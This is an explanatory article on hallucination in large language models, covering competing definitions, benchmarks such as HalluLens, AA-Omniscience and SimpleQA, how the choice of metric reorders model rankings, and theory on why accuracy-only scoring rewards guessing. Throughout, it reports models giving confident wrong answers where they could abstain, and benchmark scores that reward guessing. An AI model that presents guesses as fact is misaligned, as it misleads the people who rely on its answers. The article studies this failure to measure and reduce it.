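# Hallucination in large language models as a systemic risk: how it is measured and what it means for high-stakes use

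## What counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. Developers first fit it to an enormous body of writing, its training data, and then adjust it to follow instructions and answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots of this kind. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, in its advice to life scientists, explains that the model produces a plausible continuation and does not look up a verified fact. Its sentences can therefore be fluent but false.

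In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another said it was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for more context. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The plausibility matters as much as the falsehood. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that older and weaker language models often produced obvious nonsense, which made their errors easy to spot.

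### One word for several failures

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the term's meaning has changed. It began in machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term came to mean a false statement about the world.

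The term also covers invented objects, such as a court case, journal article or product that does not exist. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) recounts the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York attorney did his legal research with ChatGPT and the judge found fabricated citations and quotations in the brief. An invented case is also a falsehood about the world, but it requires a different check. A search will show that the case cannot be found, whereas someone has to read the judgment to discover that a real case has been described falsely.

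The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one of these meanings but not under another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who tests general knowledge would call it correct.

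One proposed definition requires every test to state three things: the reference that settles what is true (a document, a database, the real world), the part of that reference the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under those settings. A claim that the reference can neither confirm nor rule out is labeled "unknown" and does not automatically count, so this definition is narrower than the one used in summarization. For someone who has to rely on the text, it is more useful to define a hallucination broadly, as a plausible statement by a model that is false or that is not supported by the source the model was given.

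### HalluLens: hallucination or factual error?

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests developed largely at Meta, defines a hallucination as a statement that is inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in its training data or in the user's input. Whether the statement is true about the world is a separate question, which the paper calls factuality. An "intrinsic" hallucination conflicts with the input. An "extrinsic" one is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it.

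One of their examples is a question about the latest Summer Olympics. If a model's training data ends before the 2024 Paris games and the model answers Tokyo, the answer is wrong but consistent with that data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. Neither is a popular misconception that the model learned from human writing. However, a true statement can be a hallucination if it departs from the document the user supplied.

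The two problems are treated separately because they have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without gaining any knowledge, while fresh documents can correct an out-of-date answer. This is a good reason for developers to make the distinction, but it is hard to apply because the definition requires a comparison with the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect for most commercial models. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it, and by asking about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", where any description must be made up. Whether a falsehood was already in the training data makes no difference to a patient or a judge who acts on it.

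### The dispute over the word

Many researchers dislike the term "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. Osler lists this objection and two others, that the word implies software has a human psychology and that it makes plain errors sound like an amusing quirk. Some critics prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk by someone indifferent to whether it is true. But indifference is also a human attitude, so the objection about human psychology applies to "bullshit" too.

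"Confabulation" is the clinical word for a false account that fills a gap in memory without intent to deceive. It does not imply sensory experience, as *Confabulation* (2024) notes, though like "hallucination" it is borrowed from psychiatry. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) favors "fact fabrication", among other terms. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

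The objection about perception has merit, because "hallucination" suggests a system that normally sees the world correctly and occasionally sees it wrong, whereas a language model produces true and false sentences through the same word-by-word prediction. But a new name would not settle whether a true detail counts as an error when it is missing from the source document, and that decision can double a published hallucination rate.

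### Memory, documents and "I don't know"

Most hallucination tests are either closed-book or source-grounded. In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without documents or web search, and a grader compares the answer with a known correct one. In a source-grounded test, the model writes from a document it is given, and the grader checks the text against that document.

A model can do well on closed-book questions and poorly on source-grounded ones, or the reverse. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on the same models in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a suite of tests from Google. OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on the closed-book questions and 36% on the source-grounded ones, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% and 62%. When the models could use a search engine, in a further test, they scored almost the same, with 75% for o3 and 73% for Claude. The closed-book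 scores are the share of all questions answered correctly, so a model that often declines to answer looks worse than it would on a count of false statements. Newer models have since replaced both.

Retrieval means giving a model documents to work from, which the user may attach or software may fetch from the web or an archive. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, review the evidence and conclude that retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. A model can misread a document, or fail to resolve a conflict between the document and what it learned in training. The document may also be wrong, in which case a faithful summary passes the source-grounded test but is still false. Müller and colleagues also worry that retrieval may raise readers' trust more than it raises reliability, because a citation is easier to display than to verify.

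A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, counts "I don't know" as abstention, along with expressions of high uncertainty and replies that point out a flaw in the question. It does not count a direct answer with no caveat. Each closed-book question therefore has three possible outcomes (right, wrong, or abstained), and a score that counts only right answers rewards guessing.

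Kim and colleagues argue that an admission of uncertainty should never count as a hallucination, because it warns the reader. They put this to 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination. Twenty-three agreed that admissions of uncertainty should be kept separate from hallucinations, and four said they had separated them in their own work.

Abstention is an imperfect signal of what a model knows, though, because it also depends on the prompt. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that adding an extra answer option could make models abstain on questions they were able to answer. Kim and colleagues took questions that two models had got wrong and asked them again in many paraphrases. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of these questions drew confident wrong answers under every phrasing.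 Adding an instruction that invited "I don't know" reduced the figure to 4%, mostly because the models expressed uncertainty instead.

Whether abstention helps depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a well-calibrated weather forecaster: it rains on 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is 30% confident and right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated but usually wrong. This does little harm if the user knows the model is only 30% confident, but Müller and colleagues observe that calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities, which the user may never see.

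### Four choices behind a rate

Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate has chosen which questions to ask, which unit to count, what to divide by, and who judges.

The choice of questions alone can greatly change the result. In the HalluLens test about nonexistent things, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated them as real in 66% of cases when the researchers made the names by recombining real names of species and medicines. The figure was 19% when other language models made up names of businesses, events and products.

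Hallucinations can be counted by whole answer, by marked stretch of text or by single claim, and Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* that scores from one level are not directly comparable with scores from another. Suppose a model writes ten answers of twenty claims each, with one false claim in every answer. The hallucination rate is 100% by answer but 5% by claim. The claim-level rate also depends on how finely the grader splits sentences into claims, since the number of claims is the denominator.

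Even when the questions and the unit are fixed, the choice of denominator can reverse which of two models appears to hallucinate more. The table compares two models on HalluLens's closed-book questions. Bang and colleagues report the abstentions, the accuracy and the errors among attempted questions, and the other two rows are calculated from these figures.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
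| Abstained, share of all questions | 83% | 4% |
| Correct, share of all questions (accuracy) | 9% | 53% |
| Wrong, share of all questions (wrong-answer share) | 8% | 43% |
| Wrong, share of questions attempted | 48% | 45% |
| Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly (conditional hallucination rate) | 9% | 91% |

Llama, a small model from Meta, does slightly worse than GPT-4o on one error rate, about five times better on another and about ten times better on a third, all calculated from the same set of answers. Llama also answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, which none of the three rates shows.

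Human graders are slow and expensive, so most large tests use a judge model, a language model that checks whether another model's output is right or supported. This can work well on short answers, where the HalluLens judge was about 96% accurate. On long answers, which the software first had to break into claims, its labels matched human ones only 77% of the time.

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination also depends on the instructions given to the judge. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers and then gave the same answers to seven judge models under different criteria. Under a faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if any claim in it lacks support in the short reference answer. Under a factual-correctness criterion, it is a hallucination only if a claim in it contradicts the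 reference or is specific and untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination under the first criterion but not the second.

That case is common. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, judging answers from a small Google model, marked 79% of them as hallucinated under the first criterion and 38% under the second, factual correctness. Human labelers, who followed the second criterion, also marked 38%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 moved much less on the same answers, from 45% to 36%, so strong judges differ in how much the choice of criterion affects them. The 79% is an error only if the test was meant to measure factual correctness. For a summary of a medical record, the stricter first criterion might well be the right one.

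Hallucination raises two questions. The first is what the published rates mean and which of them bear on a given use. The second is whether the errors remain separate mistakes that a user or an institution can catch, or whether they spread or coincide and harm a whole system. Even a perfectly measured rate would not be enough to answer the second question, which is the one about "systemic risk", meaning harm to the whole system.

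## AA-Omniscience: one test, several different rankings

The choice of denominator matters as much for the strongest current models as it did for Llama and GPT-4o. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy and the highest net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a closed-book test of specialist knowledge. Its conditional hallucination rate on the same questions works out at about 57%, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Each company could therefore cite accurate figures to claim that its model is the more reliable.

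### How the test works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, published the first version of AA-Omniscience in November 2025. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose these fields partly for their economic importance. Together, the six fields account for 44% of US wages.

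An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then rewrote or discarded those that were ambiguous or depended on one text. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Each question has a short, exact answer such as a name, a date or a number.

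The model is told to reply with just the answer, or to say that it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A judge model then sorts each reply into one of four groups. For one question, the model must give the heat content of a type of coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

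Some of the sorting rules are debatable. The judge must mark "1.5" as wrong if the right answer is software version "1.5.0", although most people would call that incomplete rather than made up. But a model that says it does not know who devised a thought experiment, and then suggests two philosophers, counts as abstaining.

Jackson and colleagues also made the questions hard on purpose, testing them on models from many leading developers to make sure the final set was difficult enough. The share of wrong answers on this test is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot misleads someone who asks about everyday matters. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. The researchers also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favor models from the same family.

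### The formulas

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partly correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. Together they make up all the questions, *N*. Jackson and colleagues report three measures:

- Accuracy = *c* / *N*
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*
- Conditional hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Artificial Analysis calls the third measure the "hallucination rate". The name is easy to misread, because the rate can be far higher than the chance that a given answer is wrong.

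Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, had a hallucination rate of 88%. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* correctly described this as the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, including refusals. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, from the same publisher, described it as a share of all answers, which is impossible because the model answered 54% of the questions correctly. Wrong answers made up about 40% of the total.

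The wrong-answer share, *i* / *N*, is not one of the three measures, but it is easy to recover. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy, both out of 100, leaves the wrong answers. Multiplying the conditional rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives the same result. If *A* is accuracy, *H* is the conditional rate and *S* is the net score divided by 100, then:

*S* = *A* − *H* × (1 − *A*)

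Any two of the three figures therefore determine the third.

### Four models, four orders

Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to give the right answer to 21% of the questions, so it gave a wrong answer in about 57% of those cases (12 out of 21). The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

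Gemini 4 Carbon's results depend on the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The 4% conditional rate is for the medium setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results for the high setting: 58% accuracy, a conditional rate of 11% and a net score of 54. The wrong-answer share at high effort is therefore 11% of the 42% of questions not answered correctly, or a little under 5% of all questions. At medium effort, that share must be below 4% whatever the accuracy, and below 2% if the accuracy is close to 58%.

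The table adds two models from the same announcement, Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the conditional rate of Fable 5.2 come from the formula, and the wrong-answer share, the abstentions and the last row come from simple arithmetic. "Definite answers" are those the judge marked as correct or wrong.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) |
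|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 65% | 58% | 48% |
| Net score | 67 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| Wrong-answer share | 12% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 57% | 50% | 11% | 4% |
| Abstained or partly correct | 9% | 17% | 37% | 50% |
| Wrong, share of definite answers | 13% | 21% | 7% | 4% |

The four models rank in a different order on each of the first four rows. The ranking by conditional rate exactly reverses the ranking by accuracy. Argon, the least accurate of the four, has the best conditional rate, and Fable, the most accurate, has the worst.

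### Which figure suits which user

On 10,000 questions as hard as these, Fable would return about 7,900 right answers and 1,200 wrong ones, Carbon at high effort about 5,800 and 460, and Argon about 4,800 and 210. If a research department checks every answer before using it, as a programmer can sometimes do by running the code, accuracy matters most and Fable saves the most work. If the answers go into a database unchecked, the share of wrong answers matters more, and Fable would add nearly six times as many false entries as Argon.

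The last row of the table is the most relevant for judging a single definite answer. About one in eight of Fable's definite answers was wrong, compared with one in 24 of Argon's.

The conditional rate is most useful to someone building a system that passes unanswered questions on to a search engine or a human expert. Such a system only works if the model declines questions it cannot answer correctly. Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right, so nearly all the rest could go to the expert. Fable gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it failed to get right, and the expert would never see those. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that less knowledgeable models with low conditional rates may suit work with external tools.

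The net score suits a user for whom a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good, and few people are in that position. If the harm were a little over three times the good, Fable's lead over both Gemini models would disappear.

Artificial Analysis combines the measures differently in its overall Intelligence Index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" (one minus the conditional rate) a weight of 5%. With those weights, Fable and Carbon are nearly tied at about 10 of the 15 available points, although Fable is 13 points ahead on net score. A model that abstained from every question would get 5 points.

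### How more knowledge can raise the rate

A model's conditional rate can rise even if it makes no more false statements. Per 100 questions, Argon got 48 right and 2 wrong, and it abstained or was partly correct on the other 50. If Google taught it the answers to 40 of those 50 and changed nothing else, it would get 88 right and 2 wrong, with 10 others. It would still answer 2% of all questions wrongly, but its conditional rate would rise from 4% to 17%, because the two errors would be divided by the 12 questions it didn't get right instead of 52.

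This explains only part of Fable's 57%. Fable gave about six times as many wrong answers as Argon, which is a real difference in how the two models behave when unsure.

From Argon to Carbon, accuracy rose by ten points and the conditional rate rose from 4% to 11%. By the same arithmetic, Carbon's rate would have been about 5% if it had answered more questions correctly but given no more wrong answers than Argon. Most of the rise therefore came from extra wrong answers, roughly two or three more per 100 questions.

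The press reported Carbon's result in opposite ways. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, noted that it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon. Six days later, the headline of Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, described it as the least likely to hallucinate. The December leaderboard supports both descriptions, because Carbon is well behind Argon at high effort and just ahead of it at medium effort. Neither ranking means much unless the effort setting is given. A business that switches Carbon from medium to high effort would nearly triple the model's conditional rate.

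### How to score well without being useful

Refusing to answer is the easiest way to get a low conditional rate. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate on the December leaderboard, 8%, which put it ahead of every model from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is tiny by current standards, as its name indicates 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, ranked first on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with a rate of 1%. A model with a rate of 8% gives more wrong answers than right ones unless its accuracy is above about 7%, and its accuracy can't be determined from the conditional rate alone.

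In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the lowest conditional rate (the "hallucination rate") of all the models in the original paper, at 26%. It still gave more wrong answers than correct ones, because its accuracy was only 16% and its wrong-answer share was 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22%.

The wrong-answer share has the same weakness, since a model that never answers would score 0%. Argon's 2% looks less impressive given that it gave neither a fully correct nor a wrong answer to half of the questions.

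The net score is meant to combine knowledge and caution in one number, but it can also overrate a model that rarely answers. Abstaining from every question gives a net score of 0, and so does getting half the questions right and half wrong. In the original paper, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that no real model came close to abstaining from everything. The most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. The problem is smaller now that the best models score far above 0, but it remains for weaker ones.

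Models with similar net scores can also behave very differently. Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Argon scored 46, but Opus gave about eight times as many wrong answers, which it offset with more correct ones.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to misuse because it treats wrong answers and abstentions alike. GPT-5 at high effort shared the top accuracy in the 2025 paper, at 39%, with a conditional rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 49% of the questions wrongly, which put its net score around −10. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it over Claude 4.1 Opus, which was three points less accurate but answered only 31% of the questions wrongly.

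### The 2025 rankings

The rankings have had different leaders since the test began. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, at launch, xAI's Grok 4 led on accuracy, Claude 4.1 Opus on net score (4.8) and Claude 4.5 Haiku on the conditional rate. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead on net score with 13, mainly through its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A later snapshot of *AA-Omniscience* ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first for accuracy (57%) and Grok 4.20 first for the conditional rate (17%).

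The leader also depended on the subject. In the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A law firm and a hospital would therefore have had reason to pick different models. Among models whose size was public, larger ones tended to answer more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower conditional rates.

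### Version 1.1 and claims about trends

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer separated models, and the 600 questions it had made public in 2025. It also added new questions, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones and switched to a newer judge model. Net scores fell by an average of 2 points and a median of 0.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The smaller median suggests that most models' scores barely changed and a few fell much further.

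No model got worse, because removing questions that every model gets right worsens the scores even though the replies stay the same. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20, for a net score of 40. If 20 questions that every model gets right are removed, it has 40 right answers out of 80, with 20 wrong and 20 abstentions. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, its net score falls to 25, and its wrong-answer share rises from 20% to 25%.

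The conditional rate in this example stays at 50% because questions the model got right were never in the denominator. This is an advantage when comparing versions, but it disappears once new questions replace the old ones.

Artificial Analysis warns that scores from versions 1 and 1.1 are not directly comparable, so a difference of a point or two between them is not evidence of progress or decline. The version change cannot explain the rise in the top net score from 4.8 in November 2025 to 67 in December 2026, because removing easy questions could only have made that rise smaller.

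Even a change that large can be reported as an improvement or a decline, depending on the metric. Between Claude 4.1 Opus, the net-score leader at launch, and Fable 5.2, the leader a year later, accuracy rose from 36% to 79% and the wrong-answer share fell from 31% to 12%. But the conditional rate rose from 48% to about 57%, so it would also be accurate to report that the leading model's "hallucination rate" had gone up.

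Repeated revisions also make trends hard to measure, because each time the testers remove questions that models have mastered, the share of wrong answers on the remaining set goes back up. Leaderboard figures could therefore stay flat for years while the models improved. Measuring a trend properly requires running old and new models on the same questions. Outsiders can do this with the public part of version 1.1. Across 86 models at launch, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. That agreement will last only as long as developers keep the public questions out of their training data.

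## SimpleQA: how scoring rewards guessing

Nearly all the models in the 2025 AA-Omniscience results gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones, although the prompt invited them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate text leads it to produce some falsehoods, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Later training could remove many of these falsehoods, they argue, but developers compare models mainly by accuracy, which rewards guessing over saying "I don't know".

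Much of their evidence comes from SimpleQA, a closed-book test of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

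### Why imitating text produces falsehoods

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate depends on how well it could do the simpler job of judging whether a finished text is valid.

The proof turns the model into a judge. Take all the plausible texts on some subject and divide them into valid ones and errors. Then set an exam in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The model counts as marking a text "valid" if it gives that text a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem is:

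error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the exam) − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − *δ*

Here *δ* is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the total probability of those texts in the training data.

The factor of two arises because errors make up only half the exam. Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors. Each makes up 1 in 2,000 of the exam, but if the model marks one as valid, it would write that error with a probability above 1 in 1,000. The opposite mistake is to mark a valid text as an error. If *δ* is small, the model gives low-probability texts about as much total probability as the training data does. Little of that probability goes to the valid texts among them, because they are few and each gets less than 1 in 1,000, so the rest goes to errors.

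Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If someone's birthday is absent from the training data, the model can't distinguish the correct date from the others, so it is wrong half the time when judging whether a proposed date is correct. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so a base model that names a date will almost always be wrong. Chatbots rarely misspell words, by contrast, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn.

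A second theorem estimates how many facts are missing from the training data. It uses a method of Alan Turing's, in which the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays never appear in the data, and the birthdays that appear once only help to estimate how many such people there are.

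For birthdays, the full bound is as follows, where *s* is the share of facts seen once and *N* is the number of training examples:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With 100 million examples and a *δ* of zero, a 20% share guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%, but with 10,000 examples it guarantees no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound could not be much higher, because a model that memorized every birthday in its data and guessed the others at random would have an error rate close to *s*.

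These results depend on several assumptions:

- The training data contains no errors. Real data does, so real error rates should be higher.
- Test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, which Kalai and colleagues concede is unrealistic.
- In the theorem about facts seen once, each fact is random, unrelated to the others and written in only one way.
- *δ* is small. Pretraining pushes it toward zero, but later training need not keep it there.

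The last assumption matters most for chatbots. Kalai and colleagues call a small *δ* a weak form of calibration, but *δ* concerns how closely the model imitates its training data. A chatbot that says "I don't know" far more often than its training text did could judge its own knowledge well and still have a large *δ*. The bound would then allow it to make few errors.

Some evidence supports the link with rare facts. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, cites earlier findings that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. It also found that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones, which is worrying for medicine and law because both use many rare terms.

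The theorem about facts seen once does not explain invented references, however. Authors and publishers mention their works many times, so few should appear only once, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They illustrate this with an older type of model that predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model had no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it would be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

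### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no amount of engineering can eliminate hallucination. They define hallucination as any inconsistency between a model's output and a "ground truth function" that gives the correct output for every input. They prove that no language model can learn every function a computer could calculate, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes hallucinate.

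The preprint of the Kalai paper, which OpenAI released in 2025, argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Its example is a program that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. The program can answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and do calculations such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates.

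The two positions are compatible because they treat abstention differently. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" is an inconsistency whenever the ground truth function gives some other answer. Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid response, so a model can avoid every error by answering fewer questions.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out what a system must give up to avoid errors in this way. For some families of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given program will ever stop running, no computer program can answer every case correctly. A system that must always say yes or no will therefore sometimes be wrong. A system that may abstain can avoid errors, but only by abstaining on some questions that have definite answers. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, no program can say yes to every provable statement and no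 to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result about formal questions. It does not measure how often a chatbot will get a drug dose wrong.

The claim that hallucination is avoidable offers users limited reassurance. The database-and-calculator program avoids hallucinating because it answers almost no questions. A useful model has to answer a wide range of questions and still recognize the ones it would get wrong. Abstaining when unsure also doesn't stop a model from confidently repeating falsehoods it learned from its training data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two views, arguing that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination and that scoring raises it by rewarding guesses.

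### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and none by abstaining. It should therefore always guess, even if it is picking a birthday at random and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Now suppose a wrong answer loses *L* points, while abstaining still scores 0. Answering scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than the threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). The table shows this threshold applied to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

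| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive by giving *t* points for abstaining and not penalizing errors. Subtracting one point per wrong answer produces the net score used in AA-Omniscience. On SimpleQA, a penalty of just one-twelfth of a point per wrong answer would have put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini.

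Most influential tests have no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten, including the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users' requests out of ten. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4 points and a fair reply containing hallucinations 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests will achieve little as long as the main tests reward guessing.

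That conclusion rests on an argument about incentives, not on an experiment that trained models under different scoring rules and compared the results. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, and the models' risk-taking changed with the size of the penalty. Scoring therefore affects guessing when it is part of training. It is harder to tell from outside the companies how strongly public leaderboards affect training.

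### The experiment: stating the rule in the prompt

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers and stated this in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models by adding "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule alongside each question, to existing mainstream tests.

They tried the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which each model answered a question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows average scores without and with this consistency check.

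| | No rule stated, *L* = 0 | No rule stated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

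The check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. But the share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second, fell from 44% to 14% of all questions for GPT-5 and from 30% to 20% for Claude.

With the rule stated, the check improved every score. But the third column tests a different technique from the others. When the rule told models always to answer, the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers, so nothing in that column rewards abstention. The second column shows that a penalty favors the check even if the prompt never mentions the penalty. Stating the rule also lets a cautious model guess safely when a test calls for guessing, so its caution no longer lowers its accuracy.

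GPT-5-mini's results show most clearly how scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. When the prompt told both small models always to answer, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been justified.

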